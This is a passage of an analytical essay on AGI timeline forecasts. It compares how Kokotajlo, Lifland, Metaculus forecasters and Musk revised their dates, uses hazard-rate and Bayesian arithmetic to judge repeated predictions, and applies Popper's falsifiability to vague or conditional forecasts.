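The forecasts in the table are not all for the same event. In November 2020 Kokotajlo was predicting a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In November 2023 he was predicting the automation of nearly all remote jobs. The April 2025 figure is for when he expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

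In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The project guesses that these correspond to medians of about 2070 and 2050, the two oldest in its record. If so, an increase of ten percentage points moved his median twenty years earlier. A small change in a forecast moves the median a long way when much of the probability is spread thinly over distant decades.

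Up to 2025, both men moved their dates much earlier. Lifland had discounted the views of people in AI because he suspected that the field attracts people inclined to expect AGI soon. In July 2022 he admitted that he had "badly underestimated" progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark, and moved his median date about ten years earlier. Over the next three years he moved it nearly twenty years earlier again.

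In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction and moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, a drift rate of about 3.5. Lifland's went from 2031 in April 2025 to the start of 2035, an even higher rate. At the time, Kokotajlo credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much is still missing once AI does well on benchmarks, and thought a slowdown in gains from the first stage of training had also influenced him. Lifland's reason was that he had corrected errors in the group's forecasting model.

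After all this movement, Kokotajlo's date at the start of 2026 was almost the same as the one he had given in November 2020, so comparing only those two forecasts would hide how much he had changed his mind in between.

The dates reversed direction again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. They also moved up their dates for a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

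Their main evidence was the METR time horizon. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, finds the longest tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought that this length was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimates four months, and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both changes moved his date earlier.

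The revision of 10 November 2026 was much larger. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, mainly because METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. The midpoint of that range is 50%, which puts the median around the end of 2027. That is about three years earlier than Kokotajlo's January median and about seven years earlier than Lifland's.

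The group's headline forecast, however, concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone that isn't in the table. The fair comparison is with Kokotajlo's forecast from August 2026, when he gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, all the group's authors thought it likely in 2027. That is still a big change, but it looks much smaller than a comparison with the TED-AI dates from January would suggest.

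By the end of November, Kokotajlo was forecasting yet another event, superintelligence, which he expects in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between him and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. When they discussed the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave it about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

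### The crowd on Metaculus

Individuals can change what they mean by AGI between interviews. A question on a forecasting site has written criteria, so it is a cleaner test of whether the date is moving. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has collected predictions since January 2020 of when a single AI system will pass a fixed set of tests. About 1,700 people have answered.

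| Date of reading | A quarter of the probability is before | Median | A quarter of the probability is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 4 December 2029 |
| 5 September 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 19 May 2030 |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |

The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved 502 days later in the 355 days between the first and last readings, a drift rate of 1.4 days per day. The rate was almost exactly 1 in the summer of 2025, when the median moved 68 days in 67, and about 1.5 over the following nine months. Because the forecast date moved later faster than time passed, the remaining time grew from 1.6 years to 2 years by June 2026.

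In June 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive within 143 days. In June 2026 it gave the same chance of arrival within 144 days, which put the early end of its forecast about a year later than before. The late end moved more than two years later in the same period, so the crowd became less certain as well as less optimistic.

The criteria didn't change, but the group of people answering may have, and an average can move because newcomers disagree with those who answered earlier. About thirty people joined between June and September 2025 alone. They were only about 2% of the total, though, so their answers would have to be very unusual to move a median by more than a year.

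Metaculus also has a harder question, which asks about the first "general AI" system rather than the first "weakly general" one. In June 2026 its median was February 2033, more than four and a half years later than the median for the weaker question, and the middle half of the probability ran from March 2029 to June 2041. "The Metaculus date for AGI" can therefore mean either 2028 or 2033. Both medians predate the autumn of 2026, when Hassabis and the AI Futures Project moved their dates sharply earlier, and Metaculus forecasters may have done the same since.

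### Who fits which pattern

In the two and a half years since April 2024, Musk has kept naming a date roughly one or two years away, which fits the familiar complaint that the date keeps receding. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved later even faster between 2025 and 2026, which is harder to blame on salesmanship because its forecasters have no AI company to promote. Amodei's date for powerful AI may also have moved later since 2025, by about a year at most, though his 2023 statement is not evidence of this.

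Hassabis is the clearest example of a forecaster who has moved his date earlier. Shane Legg and Ray Kurzweil have kept their long-standing dates of 2028 and 2029 almost unchanged.

Kokotajlo and Lifland fit none of these descriptions. Their dates moved earlier for years, later throughout most of 2025, and earlier again in 2026, usually together. People who postpone a deadline out of habit or self-interest would have little reason to bring it closer again. The two men work together and influence each other, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent opinions, but their dates seem to follow the news about AI in both directions. A journalist who checked on Kokotajlo only in January 2025 and January 2026 would have found AGI receding at more than three years per year, and one who checked in January and November 2026 would have found it approaching at a similar rate.

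## Does repeating the prediction every year show that it is wrong?

Someone who says every January that AGI is two years away may be reasoning correctly each time. The repetition is still evidence against them, but a few years of it is weak evidence if they claimed only even odds and strong evidence if they claimed to be nearly certain.

### Why an honest forecaster might say "two years" again

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose AGI depends on a single missing idea that some laboratory could find at any time, so the hazard rate is constant. Waiting for AGI is then like rolling a die until it shows a six. After ten rolls without a six, the expected number of further rolls is the same as it was at the start.

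Let the forecaster's median be two years. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years halves every two years:

S(t) = 2^(−t/2)

After one year this chance is 2^(−1/2), or 70.7%, so the chance that AGI arrives in the first year is 29.3%. Now suppose that s years go by without AGI. The chance of getting through another t years without it is

S(s + t) ÷ S(s) = 2^(−(s + t)/2) ÷ 2^(−s/2) = 2^(−t/2)

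The years already spent waiting do not affect the forecast. The chance of arrival in the coming year is still 29.3%, and the median remaining time is still two years. A forecaster who said "two years" in January 2024 and has seen no AGI should say "two years" again in January 2025 and January 2026. The drift rate is exactly 1, which is the pattern Axios complains about, but the forecaster has made no mistake.

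This defence doesn't suit every forecast. If reaching AGI takes a known amount of work, the remaining time should shrink as that work gets done. Amodei's forecasts are closer to this type, because he expects powerful AI to follow from scaling laws that continue to hold. A forecaster who relies on a steady trend can't excuse a postponement by saying that breakthroughs come at random.

### What the empty years cost

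A forecaster with a constant two-year median also implies a 25% chance of four years without AGI, and a 3.1% chance of ten. An unlikely outcome counts against a forecaster only if a rival thought it more likely. A twenty-year median is a realistic rival, since Patel (2025) reports that some guests on his podcast think AGI is twenty years away, while others think two. If the rival also assumes a constant hazard rate, its chance of no AGI for t years is 2^(−t/20), and its chance of arrival in any one year is 3.4%.

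| Years without AGI | Chance of this if the median is two years | Chance of this if the median is twenty years | How strongly it favours the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 93% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 87% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 81% | 6.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 71% | 23 to 1 |

A reader who starts out thinking the two forecasters are equally likely to be right should give the rival a 78% chance of being right after four years without AGI, and 96% after ten. A reader who starts out favouring the two-year forecaster by 4 to 1 should think the two almost equally likely to be right after four such years.

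The same calculation applies to Musk's forecast in April 2024 that AGI would "probably" come within two years. If he meant a constant hazard rate with a two-year median, the chance of no AGI by early December 2026 was 40%, compared with 91% under the rival forecast with a twenty-year median. Even on a strict definition of AGI, under which it clearly hasn't arrived, this result favours the rival forecast by only about 2.3 to 1.

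A forecaster can also get the date wrong and still do better than a rival. If AGI arrived three years after someone began saying "two years", that would favour them by about 4 to 1 over the rival who predicted twenty years, because the rival thought such an early arrival very unlikely. The rival does better only if AGI takes more than about seven years.

How much a single miss counts against a forecaster depends on how confident they were. A forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date also gave a 50% chance to it not arriving. No rival can have given that outcome more than 100%, so a miss can at most halve the odds favouring the forecaster over a rival. If the forecaster had said 90%, a miss could divide those odds by up to ten, and at 99%, by up to a hundred.

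Repeated predictions should not be counted as separate misses, because the periods they cover overlap. Someone who said "two years" every January from 2015 to 2024 had made ten failed predictions by January 2026. If these were ten independent tests at 50% each, the chance of failing them all would be 1 in 1,024. But together they cover only eleven years, and at the same rate the chance of eleven years without AGI is about 1 in 45. The strength of the evidence depends on the length of the wait. Otherwise, a forecaster who gave an interview every week would lose credibility about fifty times faster than one who spoke once a year, even if both made the same prediction.

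The forecaster's defence has a weakness, however, because nobody knows the hazard rate of AGI, and anyone unsure of it should treat each year without AGI as evidence that the rate is lower. Someone who thinks both forecasters equally likely to be right has a median of 5.2 years. After four years without AGI and no other news, they should lean towards the slower rate, and their median should be another 12.9 years away. So a forecaster who is open-minded about the rate should move the date later by much more than the time that has passed. Anyone who still says "two years" was either certain of the rate from the start or has seen enough progress to offset the years without AGI. AI has advanced quickly enough since 2024 that a forecaster can reasonably claim the second, but they should be able to name the progress they have in mind.

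### Changes of mind should average zero

People sometimes say that a good forecaster's revisions should be impossible to predict. The actual rule is weaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states it this way: the probability someone expects to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the one they hold now. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

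P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

If the right-hand side were larger, the person would already expect to become more confident, and should be more confident today.

Suppose it is January 2027, and the two-year forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. There is a 29.3% chance that AGI arrives within a year, in which case the probability rises to 100%. Otherwise only one year is left, and the probability falls to 29.3%. The average is 0.293 × 100% + 0.707 × 29.3% = 50%, which matches the original forecast, as the rule requires. A fall is more than twice as likely as a rise, but less than half as big. A rational forecaster will therefore usually become less confident about 2028 with each passing month.

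The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2028. It does not directly constrain median dates, and under a constant hazard rate the median date moves later every day that AGI does not arrive.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting when they concern unrelated questions. Suppose a manager has twenty separate projects and becomes more pessimistic about the deadline at every review of every project. The manager could have predicted each revision from the previous ones, so the forecast should already have included it. Such a manager either starts too optimistic or responds too slowly to bad news. AGI is a single event, so one person's repeated postponements could simply reflect that it hasn't happened yet.

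Revisions towards earlier dates deserve as much suspicion as revisions towards later ones, and perhaps more, since each year without AGI is itself a reason to move the date later. Eli Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Either AI progressed unusually fast or he was slow to recognise it, and in 2022 he admitted that he had underestimated progress.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for the opposite fault, changing one's mind too much. The test measures movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, total movement should equal, on average, the uncertainty they have lost. Someone who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20%, up to 60% and down to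 20% again has moved by 4 × 0.4², or 0.64, and is as unsure as before. A rational person who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so their expected movement can't exceed 0.16. They could still move by more than that by chance, so the test needs many forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland made their forecast dates later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026, but two closely linked records are too few to show that they overreacted.

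### Other reasons for repeating it

Constant hazard explains how an honest and rational person could keep saying "two years". There are at least three less flattering explanations.

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. The best-known case in AI may be the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Armstrong and colleagues judge that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, yet it was very inaccurate, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic of the field, predicted much more accurately. The usual remedy, which forecasters call the outside view, is to ask how long comparable efforts took instead of adding up the steps in one's own plan. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this improves accuracy in at least some fields.

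Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how even a careful engineer can make this mistake repeatedly. Until a self-driving car can stay in its lane, its designers can't test it on the road and discover that windblown rubbish is a problem. Until it can handle rubbish, it can't cover enough miles to meet many emergency vehicles. Because each obstacle becomes visible only after the previous one is solved, someone who counts the visible obstacles may find about the same number every year and sincerely estimate the same remaining time. But this can't be the whole explanation for AGI predictions. The Metaculus forecasters' date moved later in 2025 and 2026, though most of them were not predicting their own work. Hassabis was predicting his own work, and he has moved his date earlier.

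Marcus favours commercial interest as the explanation for Amodei's dates, and complains that podcasters let Amodei give new ones without mentioning the old. The incentive is real, and is easiest to see at Tesla, whose market value was $1.68 trillion in December 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, puts the share price at about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027, and concludes that investors already assume driverless cars will arrive on Musk's schedule. The penalty for being wrong has been small so far. In September 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors over Musk's self-driving timelines, accepting the argument by Tesla's lawyers that his statements were "puffery", meaning vague corporate optimism. The judge left the investors free to sue again.

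Evidence that the incentive determines the dates is much weaker. Hassabis was already running a large AI laboratory when he said AGI was at least five to ten years away. Amodei has called for legal limits on the speed of his own industry alongside his recent forecasts. That seems unlikely to attract investors, although warning that a product may be enormously powerful can also advertise it. Kokotajlo has no AI company to promote, yet his dates have often been as early as theirs.

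The third explanation is selection. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies, join them and stay. This would explain why AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers in Armstrong's corrected figures, and why the heads of AI companies in 2025 gave much earlier dates than the researchers surveyed in 2023. Both gaps could also exist because the people closest to the work know something the others don't.

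Selection explains why people inside the companies predict early dates, but not why any one person keeps postponing theirs. It could still make the industry as a whole repeat the prediction. If employees who lose faith leave and newcomers who expect AGI in two years replace them, a journalist who visits every year will always hear "two years", perhaps never from the same person twice. People who stay may also influence each other. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes the community most focused on early dates as "saying increasingly small numbers to each other" and closed to even gentle criticism. This is an outsider's impression, and the claim about shrinking numbers does not fit 2025 well, when several prominent members of that community moved their dates later.

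Having a motive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose that a chief executive would say "AGI is close" 90% of the time if it were close, and 80% of the time if it were not. Hearing the statement should raise the odds that AGI is close by a factor of 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, so a listener who thought it 50% likely should now think it about 53% likely. The closer the two percentages are, the weaker the evidence. If they are equal, the statement is no evidence either way, and the listener has to rely on other evidence. Some sceptics have motives too, because they have built their reputations on AGI being far off.

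### Musk's self-driving cars

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check which explanation fits its forecasters. Self-driving cars offer a comparison because they are much further along and Elon Musk has made forecasts about both. In April 2024, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years* placed his latest AGI forecast beside his 2019 promise of driverless taxis.

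The table lists a selection from several dozen predictions. Level five, the top of the car industry's scale, means that a car needs no human intervention.

| Forecast made | What Musk predicted | Deadline | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | The technology for a fully autonomous car | 2019 or 2020 | 5–6 years |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About the end of 2017 | 2 years |
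| October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | 1.2 years |
| February 2019 | A car that collects its owner and completes the trip without an intervention | End of 2019 | 0.9 years |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | 1.7 years |
| July 2020 | The basic functionality for level five | End of 2020 | 0.5 years |
| January 2021 | A car that drives itself more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | 0.9 years |
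| April 2022 | Cameras and software that drive as well as people do | End of 2022 | 0.7 years |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving, at level four or five | End of 2023 | 0.5 years |
| April 2025 | Owners can sleep in the car on the way, in many US cities | End of 2025 | 0.7 years |
| December 2026 | Driverless software that works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | 1.1 years |

Tesla has missed every deadline in the table that has passed. Over the eleven years from December 2015 to December 2026, its date for full autonomy slipped by ten years, a drift rate of 0.9.

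Musk's forecast from December 2015 is one of the most careful. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reports his standard, which was that the car should be less likely than a person to have an accident. He expected regulators to need at least another year, and in some places five or more. He said it was easy to build a demonstration but hard to build software for millions of different roads, and he mocked a rival's 2,000 lines of code because they could not cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth". Even so, he called full autonomy "a much easier problem than people think" and estimated that it would take thousands of people two years. This is the usual pattern of the planning fallacy, in which forecasters know why such projects run late but don't use that knowledge when they choose a date.

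He had also just moved his date earlier. Fifteen months before, he had said five or six years, and since then Tesla had released Autopilot, which could steer and change lanes on motorways. Someone repeating a number out of habit wouldn't have cut it by more than half, so the first "two years" looks like a real change of mind, prompted by progress on what turned out to be the easier part of the problem.

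Musk's later forecasts are harder to defend. If we ignore the overlapping promise of a million robotaxis, those for the end of 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 cover separate periods, so each was a new test. If each had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of missing all six would be 1 in 64, which is bad luck but not absurd. But Musk said he was certain of the 2019 forecast and "highly confident" of the 2021 one. At 80% each, the chance of six misses is about 1 in 16,000. The predicted events differ somewhat from year to year, but that hardly matters because none of them happened on time.

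Tesla eventually delivered a robotaxi service, but it came late and was much smaller than promised. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Some cars began to carry passengers without one in January 2026, eight years after the date Musk gave in 2015. By November 2026 the service ran without a supervisor in the car in eight cities or metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. On 4 December, nearly six years after the deadline for having a million, Tesla had just under 2,000 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas.

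In October the service still kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided motorways, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Owners of private Teslas are still waiting for unsupervised driving. PCWPlus' *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van* reports that in April 2026 Musk expected it in customers' cars in the last quarter of the year at the earliest, and admitted that the computers in about four million older Teslas can't run it. Six months later, Lambert reports, Tesla had postponed the date by half a year, to the second quarter of 2027, and limited the feature to owners who add their cars to the company's robotaxi fleet.

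It isn't yet clear that Tesla has met Musk's 2015 standard. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so an average driver would have a nearly even chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Lambert gives a total of nearly 2 million miles by October, which would be enough to support a firmer conclusion if Tesla published full details of every incident.

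CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025) argues that Musk believed his dates, contrary to the common view that he lied to lift the share price. It then asks why a supposed expert on autonomous driving believed them. Musk said in July 2023, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," and in October 2024 he admitted to being a little optimistic about time frames. These remarks sound sincere, but his next deadlines were no more cautious.

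In December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that the software would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as Ehsan reports. He added that actual availability would depend on regulators, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). Under an old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after n failures in n attempts, with no other information, is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After six failures that is 12.5%. Driverless Teslas now carry passengers, so the right figure may well be higher, but it would take an extraordinary amount of evidence to reach 99% for every country on Earth.

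Driverless cars did arrive, despite all these misses. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates commercially in eight states, according to Ehsan, and in October 2026 it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Musk's repeated misses were good reason to distrust his dates, but they were poor evidence about whether the technology would come.

The comparison applies only partly to AGI. It applies most directly to Musk's own AGI dates, which he also puts only a short time away, and much less to those of Hassabis or Legg. A car also has to be safe from its first day on public roads, while a company can release an AI that still makes mistakes and improve it in use. But a definition of AGI that requires every human cognitive ability has its own long list of rare cases, which may also grow as work proceeds.

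### How to tell updating from habit or salesmanship

Repeatedly asking a forecaster how likely AGI is by a fixed date is more informative than asking for a new date each time. Someone with a constant two-year median who gives 50% for a deadline two years away should give 29% when one year is left, 16% when six months are left and 8% when three months are left. A forecaster who still says "probably" in the last few months is claiming that a particular project is nearly finished. In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half of the US population by the end of that year. At the time the service covered part of one city, with a monitor in every car. When a forecaster stays confident until the deadline and then becomes confident about the next one, habit or salesmanship is the better explanation.

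The reasons for moving a date also help distinguish a considered revision from habitual postponement. Kokotajlo and Lifland published reasons for their revisions, which went in both directions and often came years before the dates fell due. A habitual postponer moves the date only when it is about to expire, and usually for no other reason. It would be an even better sign if a forecaster announced in advance which results would move the date, then moved it when those results came in. Small, frequent revisions are also a good sign. In a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, the most accurate forecasters made many small changes, while weaker ones tended to make rare, large changes or look for confirmation of their first answer.

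A forecaster's actions can help show whether a forecast is sincere, but only if an insincere forecaster would act differently. Kokotajlo planned his savings around an early date, so he stood to lose something if he was wrong. In March 2025, when Amodei was predicting that AI would soon write nearly all code, Marcus pointed to Anthropic's many vacancies for software engineers. That is weak evidence, because a company may need engineers until the change happens and people to direct the AI afterwards. The contrast is sharper at Tesla, where the AI chief planned in October 2026 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars only within the robotaxi zones. Six weeks later, Musk was 99% confident about the whole planet. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because software can work in places where a company doesn't yet offer it, but an investor would do better to plan around the AI chief's.

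A fair test needs a record of predictions that weren't selected for being right or wrong. Gizmodo set out to list Musk's worst predictions, so its list can't show how often he is right. Hudson Labs (2026), a firm that sells research tools to investors, took a better approach and scored 151 of his public predictions about Tesla since 2019 against their deadlines, including the ones that came true. A similar list for each AI forecaster would show whether their errors fall in both directions, since honest errors about dates should sometimes be too late. If a forecaster's errors are nearly all too early, and later forecasts don't adjust for this, the forecaster's sincerity does little to excuse them.

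## Why is it hard to show that such a prediction failed?

A prediction can fail only if it rules something out, and many predictions about AGI rule out very little. Some have no deadline, so no amount of waiting can prove them wrong. More often, the forecaster leaves part of the claim vague, or people change what they mean by AGI before the deadline.

### What an observation can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He rejected a rival standard, which asked whether observations could prove a statement true, partly because "unicorns exist" would meet it. Finding one unicorn would prove the claim, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he objected that nobody can definitively show it to be false. However many places people search, a unicorn could still exist somewhere else.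 By contrast, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", though no number of white swans can prove it.

A century without AGI would not refute the claim that AGI will come, because it could still arrive later. The claim that unicorns exist is hard to refute for the same reason, since one could always be living in an unexplored forest. Adding a deadline makes refutation possible. If the prediction is that AGI will exist by 1 January 2028, anyone can check on that date whether it does. The sceptic's claim that AGI will never come is like the claim that all swans are white, in that a single counterexample would refute it but no amount of waiting could prove it.

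| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will come | AGI at any time | Nothing |
| AGI will never come | Nothing | AGI at any time |
| AGI will come by the end of 2027 | AGI by then | No AGI by then |
| AGI will come by the end of 2027 if nobody slows it down | AGI by then | No AGI by then, although nobody slowed it down |
| AGI will probably come by the end of 2027 | Nothing | Nothing |

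The last row follows from the word "probably", which allows for either outcome. The result is still some evidence for or against the forecaster, but it isn't conclusive.

Even an unqualified prediction of AGI by 2027 is harder to refute than the table suggests. The Duhem–Quine thesis holds that scientists can rarely test a theory on its own. They derive a prediction from the theory together with many other assumptions, so if the prediction fails, they know only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. A forecast of AGI by 2027 might assume that AI keeps improving with more computing power, that factories deliver enough chips and that governments don't intervene. If 2028 begins without AGI, the forecaster can blame any of these assumptions and still believe that AGI is near.

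Popper did not always object to this. In the early 19th century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to require. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it must be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper contrasted them with Marxists, who had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, he argued, they blamed counter-revolutionaries without saying what to expect next.

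The astronomers' excuse led to a new prediction that could have failed, and excuses for missed AGI dates can be judged by the same test. A forecaster who blames a missed date on a shortage of electricity should be able to say what AI will do, and by when, once a company has enough power. If the forecaster says only that "it's taking a little longer," nobody can check the claim.

Popper also wanted people to agree on the test before they see the result: "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). Many AGI forecasters make their predictions without setting such criteria.

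### An undefined event

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) introduces the ninth edition of an annual survey of AI, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October 2026. The survey makes nine forecasts for the following year, and the full text of the last one is "AGI 2027" (State of AI Report, *AI predictions for 2027*, 2026).

Benaich's forecast of AGI in 2027 has no verb, definition or probability. Another forecast on the same list is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, which anyone can check by reading the card companies' rules. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone could grade the AGI forecast a year later. He contrasts it with the forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, which wrote down a definition before giving a median date of 2050. Because Benaich gives no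 definition, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap between the two dates comes from disagreement about AI and how much comes from different meanings of "AGI".

Benaich deserves credit for grading his forecasts, which few people in AI do. The State of AI Report lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Lee notes that under a strict rule in the latest edition, a forecast with several conditions has to meet all of them.

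Graders have sometimes been lenient even with forecasts that gave exact numbers, and "AGI 2027" leaves them far more freedom. One forecast from 2021 was that small image-recognition models would match the best score on a standard test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best candidate scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. It missed both targets, but the forecast was still graded as correct.

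The date is also unclear. Benaich could mean the end of 2027 or the publication of his next edition, probably in the autumn. The same problem affected one of the 2025 forecasts, which said that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. Its grade, a partial hit, came out in October 2026, before the November vote.

### Vague dates and missing probabilities

*Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, reports that by July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying on a podcast that AGI was very close and that the company's model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. "Very close" sets no deadline, so if AGI doesn't arrive by 2028, Altman can say that two years is a short time in the history of technology.

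OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left the date open in a different way when the company launched its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes his guess that people looking back in "a couple years" would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Because this is a forecast of what people will think in about 2028, no test of Astra today can contradict it.

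In the same briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". To refute this, a critic would have to show that the feeling is unreasonable, which is much harder than finding a task that Astra can't do.

Words such as "could" and "possibly" also make it hard to show that a prediction failed. In February 2025, Anthropic said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027". Taken literally, the company claimed only that the chance was above zero. Redwood Research took early 2027 to be Anthropic's prediction, as many readers would. If powerful AI is late, critics will count a miss, and Anthropic can point to the word "possibly". But Anthropic will get credit for foresight if it arrives on time, because few people will remember the hedge. In the same statement, Anthropic also said that the country of geniuses would almost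 certainly exist by 2030, a much firmer claim that would be harder to explain away if it failed.

### Built-in conditions

In 2023, Dario Amodei said that the main thing that could delay human-level AI would be a slowdown for safety reasons. Lifland and colleagues attached a similar condition to their November 2026 forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

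If a forecast assumes no slowdown in AI development and one happens, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Conditional forecasts like this are often the most useful kind. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, and a forecaster who also had to guess the government's decision would give a less helpful answer.

However, the condition must be easy to check, and the word "substantial" makes this one difficult. Suppose one leading company holds back a model for three months to run safety tests while its rivals carry on. A defender of the forecast could call that a substantial slowdown, and a critic could call it an ordinary delay. With a good condition, two people could agree on whether it was met without knowing whether the predicted event had happened.

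The word "deliberate" helps by narrowing the excuse. If AI progress stalls in 2027 because companies run short of chips or researchers run out of ideas, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong. Musk's complaints about chips, transformers and electricity give him a much broader excuse.

Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. The forecaster can honestly say that AGI is likely by then if there is no slowdown, while believing that it probably won't come by then. A newspaper that leaves out the condition would wrongly report that the forecaster expects AGI by the end of 2027.

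### Evidence inside the companies

Lifland and colleagues define the Superhuman AI Researcher by what a company would prefer, and outsiders can't observe a preference that a company hasn't acted on. A company could reach this milestone and still keep its staff, for legal reasons or out of loyalty, so outsiders might not be able to tell at the end of 2027 whether the forecast had come true.

Much of the evidence for the forecast also comes from inside the companies. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, although METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also use Anthropic's own graph of how much of its research it has automated, and self-reported figures for how much AI speeds up work, which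 they warn may be too optimistic. Benaich cites another of Anthropic's internal measures, by which its model Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These figures may well be right, but few people outside Anthropic could disprove them if they were not.

Popper required that other people be able to test any observation used to refute a theory. If only one laboratory can check whether AGI exists, its report doesn't meet that standard, whether the answer is yes or no. The laboratory might exaggerate to attract investors or stay quiet to keep a lead over its rivals. When a deadline passes without a public AGI, someone can therefore still defend the prediction by saying that one of a few laboratories has an AGI in secret. This defence gets weaker with time, because a company that had such a machine could make a great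 deal of money by selling its work, and other people would notice the results.

### Redefining AGI or dropping the term

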